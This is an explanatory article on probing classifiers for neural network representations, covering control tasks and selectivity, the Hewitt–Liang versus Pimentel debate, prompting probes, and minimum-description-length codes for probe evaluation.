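# Information-theoretic probing and the dispute over what probe accuracy measures

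## What a probe is and why its accuracy came into doubt

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of an input from the internal vectors of a neural network. The property might be a word's part of speech, the tense of a sentence or the presence of a lion in a photograph. The network's weights stay fixed while the probe is trained. If the probe predicts well on new examples, researchers usually conclude that the network "encodes" the property. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) date the peak of this work to between 2016 and 2019 in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks. Between 2019 and 2021, computational linguists published several papers disagreeing about whether a probe's accuracy justifies that conclusion and what "encodes" should mean.

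### The procedure

The standard case is part-of-speech tagging, which means deciding whether each word is a noun, a verb, an adjective and so on. The researcher starts with text that human annotators have already tagged. For English this is usually the Penn Treebank, a corpus of news prose with a set of 45 tags. She runs each sentence through the network and saves the vector that one chosen layer computes for each word, which is the word's representation at that layer. She then trains the probe to predict each word's tag from its vector. The probe's accuracy is the share of words it tags correctly in sentences it wasn't trained on. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov used a training set of 950,028 words from 39,832 sentences and a test set of 56,684 words.

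The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies the vector h by a matrix of learned weights W, adds a constant for each tag, and turns the 45 resulting scores into probabilities: p(tag | h) = softmax(Wh + b). A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) puts one or more hidden layers, often with 1,000 units each, between the vector and the scores, so it can pick up combinations of features that a linear probe misses.

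Two other common tasks concern grammatical relations between words. In a dependency tree, every word except the root depends on another word, called its head. In dependency edge prediction, the probe identifies a word's head. In dependency labelling, it is given both words and names the relation between them. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, illustrate the tasks with "love is blind" and "greed can blind love". "Love" is a noun in both, but it is the subject of the first and the direct object of the second, while "blind" is an adjective in the first and a verb in the second. A word-level probe receives only the vectors of the words being classified, so it can distinguish these uses only if the vectors contain information about the rest of the sentence.

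ELMo and BERT, two language models from 2018, produce contextual representations, so a word such as "blind" gets a different vector in each sentence. ELMo runs two layers of recurrent network over the sentence in both directions, while BERT is a transformer, which relates all the words to each other at once. Both are old by the standards of 2026, but most of the experiments in the dispute used them. Researchers used type-level vectors, which are the same wherever a word occurs, as baselines. fastText learns such vectors from large amounts of text. A one-hot vector is cruder. It has one position per vocabulary word, with a 1 in the position of the word at hand and 0 everywhere else, so it encodes only the word's identity.

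### Accuracy and bits

Accuracy looks only at a probe's top guess. Much of the later argument uses a finer measure, which counts bits.

Suppose that half of the words in a text are nouns, a quarter verbs, an eighth adjectives and an eighth adverbs. The entropy of the tag, H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t), is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits. This is the average length per tag of the best possible code, which uses one bit for a noun and three for an adverb. A code built on the false belief that the four tags are equally common uses two bits for every tag. Its average length is the cross-entropy, −Σ p(t) log₂ q(t), where p is the true distribution and q the believed one. The 0.25 bits added by the false belief are the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative.

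For each word, a probe outputs a probability distribution q over the tags, and its loss on that word is −log₂ of the probability q gives the true tag. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is 0.15 bits; if it is 0.51, the loss is 0.97 bits. Accuracy counts both predictions as correct. The conditional entropy H(T | R) is the uncertainty about the tag that remains given the representation R, and a probe's expected cross-entropy is never less than H(T | R). The cross-entropy measured on test data can therefore overestimate the remaining uncertainty but, with enough data, cannot underestimate it.

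### Simple probes or complex ones

Researchers gave reasons on both sides well before the dispute itself began. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) studied image classifiers and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They argued that because each layer computes its output from the layer below, information about the right answer can only stay level or shrink at higher layers, by the data-processing inequality. Yet linear probes do better at higher layers. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, the error of a linear probe fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. An increase in information cannot explain this improvement. Alain and Bengio illustrated the point with a picture of a lion beside a hex dump of the image data. The dump contains all the information in the picture, but nobody could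 recognize the lion from it in time to run. "Computational convenience matters", they wrote, and a linear probe measures one sort of convenience. Training a linear probe is also a convex problem, so it has no false optima.

Researchers use larger probes because a network may encode a property non-linearly. Alain and Bengio noted that training pushes only the last layer towards linear separability and that any separability in lower layers is a by-product. In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) built ten probing tasks for sentence vectors, with 100,000 training sentences per task, so that they could train MLPs with many parameters in case a property was encoded non-linearly. When a linear probe fails, the property may be missing or may be encoded in a form the probe can't read. An MLP can detect non-linear encodings, but when it succeeds,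 it may have computed the property itself.

### The untrained networks

That second doubt became hard to ignore once people probed untrained networks. Alain and Bengio had already seen a hint of it on handwritten digits, where the random layers of an untrained network cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Conneau and colleagues saw it again with sentences. One of their tasks asks whether someone has replaced a noun or verb with an ill-fitting one. The probe reached 73.3% accuracy on a recurrent encoder with random weights and pretrained fastText vectors, and 73.2% on the same encoder trained on English–French translation.

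Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, measured the effect for tagging. They trained LSTMs (recurrent networks that process a sentence word by word, updating an internal state) on four objectives: translation, language modelling, predicting the neighbouring sentence, and reproducing the input. They kept the source and amount of training text comparable, and added LSTMs with random weights. The probe was an MLP with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. They also reported a baseline without a network, which gives each word its most frequent tag in the training data. Then they cut the probe's training set to a tenth and to a hundredth.

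| Share of probe training data | Most frequent tag per word | Untrained LSTM, first layer | Best trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9 | 93.7–93.8 | 97.0 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.5–90.6 | 96.1 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

When the probe is trained on all the data, the untrained network achieves more than half of the best trained network's gain over the baseline. Its accuracy falls to about seven points below the baseline when the probe gets only 1% of the data, while the trained network's accuracy barely changes. Zhang and Bowman attributed this to memorisation. A random LSTM's state retains the words of a sentence in scrambled form, so a probe with enough examples can identify nearby words and memorise which tags go with which configurations. They tested this by training classifiers to identify a neighbouring word from the state, and the untrained networks outperformed every trained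 one.

They took this as evidence that the trained networks' tagging scores come from learned syntax rather than recoverable word identities. The comparison seems to support that, but it does not settle how much of the 97.0 comes from memorisation, because a probe on trained vectors can memorise too, though less easily. The remedy is also unsatisfying because the trained network's advantage is 3 points or 20 depending on how many labelled sentences the experimenter gives the probe, and the number of sentences is not a property of either network.

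### If nothing is lost, anything can be learned

Hewitt and Liang (2019) described the general problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. If a representation is lossless, meaning that the input could in principle be recovered from it, then a flexible enough probe can learn any task from it, given enough labelled examples.

If no two words in context ever receive exactly the same vector, then there is, at least in principle, a lookup from each vector back to its sentence and position. Combining this lookup with any rule that assigns tags to words in sentences gives a rule that assigns tags to vectors. A flexible enough family of classifiers contains a close approximation to that rule, and training on enough labelled data will find it. This argument doesn't depend on syntax or on what the network learned, so it applies equally to a network with random weights and to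 arbitrary labels.

The assumption that different sentences get different vectors is mild. Pimentel and colleagues point out that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so even vectors drawn at random from a Gaussian would coincide with probability zero. Their argument ignores the finite precision of real computers. The assumption fails for type-level vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence. A probe on one-hot vectors can do no better than the best single guess for each word. Consistent with this, Zhang and Bowman's probes on word embeddings alone scored about 90%, close to the baseline's 89.9%, whether or not the embeddings had been trained.

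In practice the data and the probe are both finite, which is why the untrained network in the table scores below 97. The score therefore reflects the probe and its training set as well as the representation, and the argument offers no way to separate their contributions. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the probe should be restricted, while Pimentel and colleagues concluded from the same fact that there was no need to restrict it.

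### Who answered whom

- September 2019: Hewitt and Liang, at Stanford, proposed running every probe on randomly assigned labels as well, and reporting the difference in accuracy, which they called selectivity.
- March 2020: Voita and Titov, at Edinburgh and Amsterdam, objected that Zhang and Bowman had needed to shrink the data, and Hewitt and Liang the probe, to get sensible gaps. They replaced accuracy with codelength, the number of bits it takes to send the labels to someone who has the vectors.
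- April 2020: Pimentel and colleagues, at Cambridge, ETH Zürich and Facebook AI Research, called Hewitt and Liang's question, whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task, "a false dichotomy". They defined probing as estimating mutual information and recommended the most accurate probe available.
- September 2020: *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) adopted their formulation.
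- October 2020: Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, a team that shared three members with the April paper, agreed that probing is "nonsensical" under the April definition. They added that a search for simplicity alone crowns the one-hot vector, and proposed to report accuracy and complexity together.
- September 2021: *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) continued the information-theoretic line, with description length, Pareto probing and a theory of usable information all in its bibliography.

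Barez and colleagues describe a parallel line of work that went beyond testing what a probe could predict. Giulianelli and colleagues in 2018 and Elazar and colleagues in 2021 used probes to alter the network's vectors, then observed the effect on its output.

### Four things "encoded" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word in four senses. First, a property may be present, meaning that the vector gives some information about it to a probe with unlimited computing power. By the lossless argument, this is true of almost any property of the text and almost any contextual network, trained or not. Second, the property may be easy to extract, meaning that a simple rule or a handful of examples is enough. The last row of the table above is a measurement of this kind. Third, it may be extractable by a particular probe, such as a linear classifier, though perhaps not by another.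 Fourth, the network may use it, meaning that changing the property inside the vectors changes what the network does. Barez and colleagues hold that probe accuracy alone never shows that the network uses a property, since a vector can contain leftover information that no later layer uses.

The four can differ within a single experiment. Conneau and colleagues included an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce a sentence from its vector, and trained a probe to identify which one of 1,000 words the sentence contained. The probe was right 17.5% of the time on the autoencoder's vectors and 88.8% of the time on vectors from the same architecture with random weights. The autoencoder's vectors presumably contain the words, and its decoder presumably uses them, since it has to reproduce the sentence. Conneau and colleagues guessed that the vectors encode the words in a complex form that their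 MLP probe could not easily read.

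## Control tasks with randomly assigned labels

A word's part of speech depends mostly on which word it is. Zhang and Bowman's baseline, which gives each word its most frequent tag, gets about 90% of English tags right. So a probe that can identify the word from its vector and store a tag for each word will score well even if the network does not group words by part of speech. To measure how much a given probe can memorize in this way, Hewitt and Liang proposed training the same probe a second time, on labels that have nothing to do with grammar.

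*Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt's blog post about the paper, explains the worry with a toy language. The language has three parts of speech, Q, R and S, and a network turns each word into one of two symbols, M or N. A probe that sees only the symbols cannot separate R from S, and the researcher correctly concludes that the network doesn't separate them either. Now suppose that the representation also encodes the identity of the word. The probe can then learn each word's part of speech from the labelled examples, and the results no longer show that the network fails to separate R from S. The post compares the network to a camera, which hasn't learned to classify images just because a neural network can label its photographs.

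### Building the labels

Hewitt and Liang require a control task to assign each word type a label by an independent random draw (randomness) and to give every token of that type the same label (structure). No network can have learned the random labels in advance, but a probe can learn them from the training sentences and apply them to the same words in the test sentences.

For tagging, the researcher draws one of the 45 tags at random for each word type in the vocabulary. Hewitt and Liang drew the tags according to their frequencies in the corpus, so the control labels contain about as many nouns as the real ones. A function C gives each type v a label C(v), and the i-th word of a sentence, xᵢ, gets the label C(xᵢ) regardless of the surrounding words.

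Dependency edges need a different control task, because the label is the position of another word and sentences differ in length. Each word type is randomly assigned one of three rules with equal probability: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. The table applies these rules to "love is blind" and "greed can blind love", using assignments invented for the illustration.

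| Word | Real tag | Control tag | Real head | Control rule | Control head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| love | noun | determiner | blind | first word | love |
| is | verb | noun | blind | itself | is |
| blind | adjective | number | none (root) | last word | blind |
| | | | | | |
| greed | noun | preposition | blind | last word | love |
| can | modal verb | noun | blind | first word | greed |
| blind | verb | number | none (root) | last word | love |
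| love | noun | determiner | blind | first word | greed |

"Blind" is an adjective in one sentence and a verb in the other, but its control tag is "number" in both. "Love" always attaches to the first word, which is "love" itself in one sentence and "greed" in the other. (Edge prediction doesn't score the root of a sentence, here "blind".) Knowing English doesn't help predict these labels. To get a control tag right, the probe has to identify the word from its vector and output the label it stored for that word during training. It can only guess the labels of words that never occurred in training, so control accuracy has a ceiling somewhat below 100%.

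Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The idea is that a probe with low control accuracy cannot store an arbitrary label for every word. If it still tags real text well, the vectors presumably already group words in a way that matches the tags, leaving the probe little to learn. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang preferred to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

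### How much the probes could memorise

Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on vectors from the first of ELMo's two recurrent layers, using the Penn Treebank's 39,832 training sentences, and report accuracy on its development set. For tagging they used linear probes and MLPs with one and two hidden layers. For edges they used a bilinear probe instead of a linear one. It scores each candidate head j for word i as hⱼᵀAhᵢ + b, where A is a matrix of learned weights, and turns the scores into probabilities over the words of the sentence. The MLPs for edges take the same two vectors, concatenated. By default, the hidden layers had 1,000 units and the probes had no regularisation.

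| Probe | Setting | Tagging | Control | Selectivity | Edges | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (tagging), bilinear (edges) | default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| | dropout 0.4 | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| | chosen for selectivity | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
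| | dropout 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| | chosen for selectivity | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | default | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| | dropout 0.4 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 | 94.7 | 93.5 | 1.3 |
| | chosen for selectivity | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

The default MLP with one hidden layer is more accurate than the linear probe by 0.1 percentage points in tagging and by 21.6 points on random tags. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the small gain in tagging may come from the MLP's flexibility. Even the linear probe, which many people had thought too simple to learn anything by itself, memorises enough to get 71.2% of the random tags right.

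The edge results are less clear. The default MLP with one hidden layer learns the random attachments slightly better than the real ones, so its selectivity is negative. But the MLPs are three to five points more accurate than the bilinear probe on the real edges, and Hewitt and Liang accepted that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of ELMo's information about syntax. They allowed that one might choose an MLP in such a case and tune it for selectivity. Selectivity figures for the two tasks are not comparable, because a random choice among three rules is much easier to memorize than one among 45 tags.

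Next, Hewitt and Liang tried to make the probes more selective by limiting their complexity. They write of six methods but describe five:

- a smaller hidden layer or, for linear and bilinear probes, a weight matrix of lower rank (down to 2 for tagging and 5 for edges);
- dropout, which switches off a random share of the units at each training step (20% to 80%);
- fewer training sentences (4,000 or 400);
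- weight decay, which penalises large weights;
- early stopping, after between 50,000 and 1,500 training steps instead of 100,000.

Shrinking the hidden layer was the best way to raise selectivity in tagging. Going from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the real accuracy of the MLP with one hidden layer by 0.1 points and its control accuracy by 12.2 points. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity in tagging, which suggests that the real tags take fewer examples to learn than arbitrary ones. In edge prediction, however, smaller training sets hurt accuracy badly. Weight decay was most useful for edge prediction. Early stopping helped the MLPs in edge prediction but did little for tagging. No method worked over a broad range of settings, so finding a selective MLP requires a search.

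Two of the tagging probes that Hewitt and Liang chose for selectivity allow a comparison they don't make. The linear probe has rank 10, so it reduces the vector to ten numbers and computes the 45 scores from those. The MLP with one hidden layer also has ten hidden units according to the caption of the results table, though a sentence in the running text gives the MLPs 45. If the caption is right, the two probes have weight matrices of the same shape and differ only in the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Control accuracy is 64.0 for the linear probe and 80.6 for the MLP, so a probe's capacity to memorise would depend on more than its size.

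### Why dropout failed

Dropout was the most popular way to regularize a probe at the time, but it mostly didn't work on the MLPs. In part-of-speech tagging, it even slightly raised accuracy on the control task, from 92.8% to 93.4% with one hidden layer and from 93.2% to 94.1% with two.

The reason seems to be that researchers use dropout to reduce overfitting, where a model does better on its training examples than on new ones. Hewitt and Liang point out that closing this gap is not enough to make a probe selective. Memorising word types is not overfitting in this sense. "Blind" has the same control label in the training and test sentences, so a probe that has stored the label does equally well on both, and dropout is unlikely to discourage this. Dropout at 0.4 also leaves a 1,000-unit probe with about 600 active units at each training step, when ten are nearly enough for the real task.

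Dropout increased the selectivity of the simpler probes in Hewitt and Liang's table, from 26.0 to 29.8 for the linear probe and from 6.6 to 16.7 for the bilinear one. But they write that it did so only for the MLP with one hidden layer on edges. They also give 16.7 as the bilinear probe's selectivity without dropout, which makes the default probe look far more selective than it was. They appear to have taken the number from the wrong row, since 89.0 minus 82.4 is 6.6.

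### Which mistakes the probes make

Hewitt and Liang also trained ten linear probes and ten MLPs on tagging and compared their errors by hand. The MLPs did better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", where the annotators had tagged "rental" as an adjective. The linear probes did better on singular proper nouns that end in -s. In "Environmental Systems Co.", for example, the MLPs tended to tag "Systems" as a plural proper noun. Hewitt and Liang hypothesized, but did not test, that an MLP can detect plurality and proper-name status separately and combine them into a category that the probed network may not use.

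### The objections of Pimentel and colleagues

Pimentel and colleagues agreed that probing needs a controlled baseline but rejected Hewitt and Liang's design. They proposed control functions, which alter the representation instead of the labels.

One of their complaints is that a control task has an optimal solver with no learned parameters. It looks up each word in the training set and returns the label found there, or the most common label if the word is new. Its accuracy is 1 minus the product of the share of new words and the error rate of guessing the most common label. If 3% of the test words are new and the most common label is correct for an eighth of them, the accuracy is 1 − 0.03 × 0.875, or about 97.4%.

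All of this is true, and Hewitt and Liang had said nearly as much when they described the ceiling on control accuracy. But it doesn't seem to count against them. They built the control task to expose memorising, and it does so for a lookup table, which only memorises. On real tags, the table can do no better than predict each word's most frequent tag, which is about 90% accurate. On control tags, it should match or beat the best MLP's 94.1%, so its selectivity is negative.

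The objection about ambiguity is more serious. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it one fixed label, which leaves out the part of tagging that requires context. Hewitt and Liang did this deliberately because they wanted a task that a probe could solve by memorising word types, so selectivity measures only that shortcut. A probe might also memorise tags for combinations of neighbouring words, as Zhang and Bowman thought their probes on untrained networks did, and a control task would not detect this. Hewitt and Liang's own results include an example. A linear probe on the output of an untrained recurrent network, run over ELMo's word-level vectors, reached 96.3% accuracy with a selectivity of 20.6. The network had learned nothing about context, so anything the probe learned about using context came from its own training labels. Its selectivity was still far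 above the 4.5 of the default MLP on trained ELMo vectors.

Pimentel and colleagues also asked why memorising should count against a probe. Speakers of a language memorise a great deal, including its words, and a researcher who maximises selectivity will choose probes that are bad at memorising. This objection seems partly misdirected, because Hewitt and Liang wanted high accuracy as well as high selectivity. They also penalised what the probe memorises from labelled examples during its own training, whereas a speaker's vocabulary would correspond to something inside the network being probed.

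Selectivity is harder to interpret when the real task can also be solved by memorizing words. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, for two properties of a word: its lexeme (the dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked") and its inflection (plural, past tense and so on). Their control tasks gave every word form a random class. Linear probes for inflection had selectivities of 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Linear probes for the lexeme were 80% to 100% accurate in the early layers of the English models, but their selectivity stayed near zero. Li and Subramani took this to mean that surface correlations explain most of the lexeme accuracy. But a word's form nearly determines its lexeme, so the real task, like the control task, is a lookup by word form. Even if a network's representations identified every word perfectly, a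 probe would score high on both tasks and its selectivity would be close to zero. Li and Subramani also note that the lexeme and inflection tasks differ in difficulty, since there are far more lexemes than inflections.

The last disagreement is over what low selectivity means. Pimentel and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the errors on "Systems". They argue that more complex probes are more accurate, so on the whole they misrepresent the network less often than selective ones. They made the same reply to a second example, in which an MLP tags no better from ELMo's second layer than from a baseline built on ELMo's word-level vectors (97.0 against 97.1). For tagging, this argument is weak, because the MLP is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe. It also doesn't address Hewitt and Liang's question of whether a probe's particular distinctions come from the network or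 from the probe, because a total score can't show where they come from. Selectivity alone can't settle that question either. Accuracy and selectivity rank ELMo's two recurrent layers in opposite orders, and the blog post says the selectivity result "merely reopens the question".

### A prompting probe with high control accuracy

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe itself can learn a control task, since the labels are random. If that were strictly so, control accuracy would be a measurement of the probe and of nothing else. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found that it isn't. (Cotterell had also been an author of the 2020 critique.)

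Li and colleagues set out to probe without a separate classifier. They wrote each tagging example as text, with the sentence first, then a separator, the word in question and an end marker. The language model GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) then predicted the next symbol from a set of new symbols, one per tag. Training adjusted only a prefix of 200 vectors in front of the input and left GPT-2's weights fixed. They compared this method with an MLP and a linear classifier (logistic regression) on GPT-2's vectors, running all three on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights.

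| Probe | Trained GPT-2: tagging | Control | Selectivity | Random GPT-2: tagging | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a good probe should find nothing in it. Prompting was the best of the three methods by this test. Its accuracy on the random network was 13.14%, barely above the 12.58% from always guessing the most common tag, and it was the most accurate on the trained network. But it was the worst by Hewitt and Liang's test, because it learned the random tags better than the other two and had the lowest selectivity.

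Li and colleagues then measured control accuracy on the random network. It fell for all three probes, including from 74.48% to 7.66% for prompting. Since the probe and the labels were the same, the difference has to come from the network. They concluded that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe.

This refutes the claim that only the probe matters in a control task. It is less of a problem for selectivity as Hewitt and Liang used it, because the blog post defines selectivity as what a family of probes achieves on a given representation. Hewitt and Liang had already seen control accuracy change with the representation, but in the other direction. Their linear probe's control accuracy (accuracy minus selectivity) was 75.7 on the untrained recurrent network and 71.2 on ELMo's first layer, so the untrained network was easier to memorise from. The two results may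 differ because Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word-level vectors under the untrained layers, while Li and colleagues randomised GPT-2 itself.

The test on a random network is also open to doubt. A learned prefix can act only through the network's own computations, so it may fail on a random network simply because there are no useful computations for it to steer. Li and colleagues suggest something similar. On the trained GPT-2, however, the prefix taught the model an arbitrary tag for most words, so the method does involve some learning. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the prefix might also learn the real task by itself.

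### Control tasks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use control tasks much as Hewitt and Liang designed them. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) built one for part-of-speech tagging in six languages, including Swahili, Hausa and isiXhosa, and ran it on seven language models using an MLP with 50 hidden units. Selectivity was low in the early layers, rose through the middle ones and was positive in every layer for all the languages except Igbo. Li and Subramani tested much newer models than Hewitt and Liang did in 2019 and also found that linear probes were on average more selective than MLPs, for both properties, although the MLPs predicted the lexeme more accurately.

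The design doesn't work for every probing task. Aduah and Meyer also probed for the topic of a news article and for names of people and places. A topic belongs to a whole text, so there is no word type to attach a random label to. Names can span several words, and Aduah and Meyer found no obvious way to extend the rule to them. For both tasks, they used untrained networks for comparison instead.

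Control tasks can also assign random labels by a property other than the word, if a probe might exploit that property. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied models that write out their reasoning step by step before answering. They copied the internal vector from one position in the written reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. They then trained a linear probe to predict this outcome from the vector. Vectors from early in the reasoning produce the right answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by inferring the vector's position and predicting the success rate for that position.

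Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two control probes for each task. In the origin control, all the vectors at a given position share one random label, so a probe can succeed only by recovering the position. In the within-position control, they shuffled the real outcomes among the vectors at the same position. This preserves each position's success rate but randomizes which questions succeed. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random successful vector above a random unsuccessful one, where 0.5 is chance. Averaged over 25 tasks on LLaMA 3.1 8B, the real probe scored 0.836, the origin control 0.615 and the within-position control 0.552. So position carries some usable signal, but most of the probe's performance comes from something else. On one task with Qwen 2.5 7B, however, the probe scored 0.524, slightly below its origin control.

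*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a similar control for models trained on small formal tasks, such as tracking whether a count is odd or even. The control swaps whole label sequences between inputs, which again preserves the label distribution at each position. The control probes stayed within about 0.002 of the accuracy that position alone allows. On the odd-even task, they scored 0.500, while probes trained on the real labels scored at least 0.9997.

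Many recent papers use a weaker version of the control task that gives each example its own random label, independent of the others. Barez and colleagues define it this way in their survey, without the condition about word types. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffled the labels of a three-way task and reported an average probe accuracy of 0.332 over 13 models, compared with 0.69 to 0.91 with the real labels. The paper takes the difference as evidence that the probe isn't just separating arbitrary classes, but even an enormous MLP would score about a third on new examples labeled this way, because nothing it memorized in training applies to them. Hewitt and Liang had distinguished their tasks from fully random labels of this sort, which Zhang and colleagues had used in 2017 to study overfitting.

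The n-gram control in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) seems to partly have the same problem. For word-level classification, the paper follows the 2019 method. For predicting statistics of short word sequences, it gives every sequence a random target but draws the targets separately for the training and test sets, so what the probe memorises about a sequence in training doesn't help it on the test set.

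Randomising labels one by one is useful for detecting leakage between the training and test data. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) looks for traces of benchmark questions that a model saw in training, and he requires a run of the whole procedure on random labels. If the probe beats chance on them, information has leaked, usually through the way the researcher scaled the features or split the examples. To find out what a probe can achieve without the model, he trains it on surface features of the text, such as length and character patterns.

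The random labels also need to occur in the same proportions as the real ones. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) probed vision-language models for the answer letter to 191 multiple-choice questions and used a control label drawn uniformly from A to D. The real answers were 71 As, 70 Bs, 27 Cs and 23 Ds, so a probe that always predicts A gets 37% on the real labels and about 25% on the control. Its selectivity is about 12 points even though it uses no information from the model. The main finding still holds, because selectivity was above 25 points at the position where the paper claims to find answer information. At a second position it was below 10 points, which the paper treats as no information. Hewitt and Liang avoided this problem by drawing their random tags in proportion to the real ones.

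## Description length of the labels

With multi-layer perceptrons, Hewitt and Liang had to search for smaller probes to get a clear gap in accuracy between real and random tags. Voita and Titov kept the probes and replaced accuracy with the number of bits it would take to send all the labels to someone who already has the representations. They argued that this codelength separates real tags from random ones without any search, because it includes the effort needed to reach a given accuracy.

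### A probe as a code

Alice has the representations x₁, …, xₙ of n words and their labels y₁, …, yₙ. Bob has only the representations. If there are K possible labels and the two have agreed on nothing else, Alice can number the labels and spend log₂ K bits on each word. For the 950,028 training words of the Penn Treebank and its 45 tags, this uniform code costs about 5.2 million bits, or 5.49 bits per word. (Voita and Titov's compression ratios only work out if their kbit is 1,024 bits, which makes the uniform code 5,095 kbits.)

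A probe can shorten the message, because its probabilities define a code in which a label of probability p costs about −log₂ p bits. If Bob had the same probe as Alice, she could send every label with the code for that word. The total would be

L = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ).

The code length of the labels, given the probe's predictions, is the probe's cross-entropy summed over the words instead of averaged. So anyone who trains a probe with the usual loss is already looking for a short code. Codewords have whole numbers of bits, but Blier and Ollivier (2018) explain in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* that the rounding adds at most one bit to the entire message. Voita and Titov took both of their codes from that paper.

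Bob doesn't have the probe, so Alice must count the bits needed to describe it as well as the labels. Blier and Ollivier showed why using MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, with random labels in place of the real ones. An ordinary network can memorise such labels. Its loss then falls towards zero, so the message would be nearly empty if the network's description weren't counted. But almost no sequence of random labels has a short description. There are 65,536 possible sequences of 16 yes-or-no labels and only 255 messages shorter than 8 bits, so fewer than one sequence in 256 can be sent in under 8 bits. The missing bits must be in the network's weights. When Blier and Ollivier trained a network to minimise the total codelength of labels and weights, its codelength on the random labels settled at that of the uniform code, and the weights ended up containing no information. On the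 true labels, the total was below the uniform code, and the weights accounted for half of it.

The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, counts both the length of a model and the length of the data encoded with it. According to Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, the principle holds that the shortest description of some data provides the best explanation of them. In probing, the model is the probe and the data are the labels. On average, the encoded labels can't be shorter than the conditional entropy H(Y | X), whatever the probe. Describing the probe adds further length, which depends on how simple a rule the representations allow.

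### The variational code

In the simplest scheme, the two-part code, Alice sends the weights θ first and then the labels:

L(two-part) = L(θ) − Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ).

A probe with 1,024 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units and 45 outputs has about 2.07 million weights. Sending them at 32 bits each takes 66 million bits, nearly 13 times the length of the uniform code.

Alice can do better if she and Bob first agree on a prior probability distribution α over the weights and a precision ε. If she rounds m weights to precision ε, they fall in a small box of volume ε^m, with prior probability of about α(θ)ε^m. Naming that box takes −log₂(α(θ)ε^m) bits. This is still wasteful, because every weight gets the same precision even though many hardly affect the predictions.

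The variational code lets the precision vary. Alice looks for a distribution β over the weights, for example a separate bell curve for each weight, narrow where the exact value matters and wide where it doesn't. The bits-back argument, which Voita and Titov trace to Hinton and van Camp in 1993, turns β into a message:

1. Alice draws a set of weights θ from β. Drawing at random uses up random bits, −log₂(β(θ)ε^m) of them. In place of coin flips, she uses the bits of some other message that she has to send Bob anyway.
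2. She sends θ with the code that the prior defines, which costs −log₂(α(θ)ε^m) bits.
3. She sends the labels with the probe θ, which costs −Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) bits.
4. Bob now has the representations and the labels, so he can repeat Alice's search and find the same β. From β and θ he works out which random bits she must have used, and so reads the other message at no extra cost.

Subtracting the bits Bob gets back in step 4 from the cost in step 2 leaves log₂(β(θ)/α(θ)). The precision cancels out. Averaged over draws from β, this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between β and the prior, so the whole message costs

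L(variational) = KL(β ‖ α) − E_{θ∼β} Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ).

The first term is the code length of the model and the second is the code length of the data. Suppose a weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the probe needs the weight to be near 2. If β has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1, encoding the weight takes 5.5 bits. If a standard deviation of 0.5 is precise enough, it takes 3.3 bits. A weight whose β is the same as its prior takes no bits, and the probe presumably doesn't need it.

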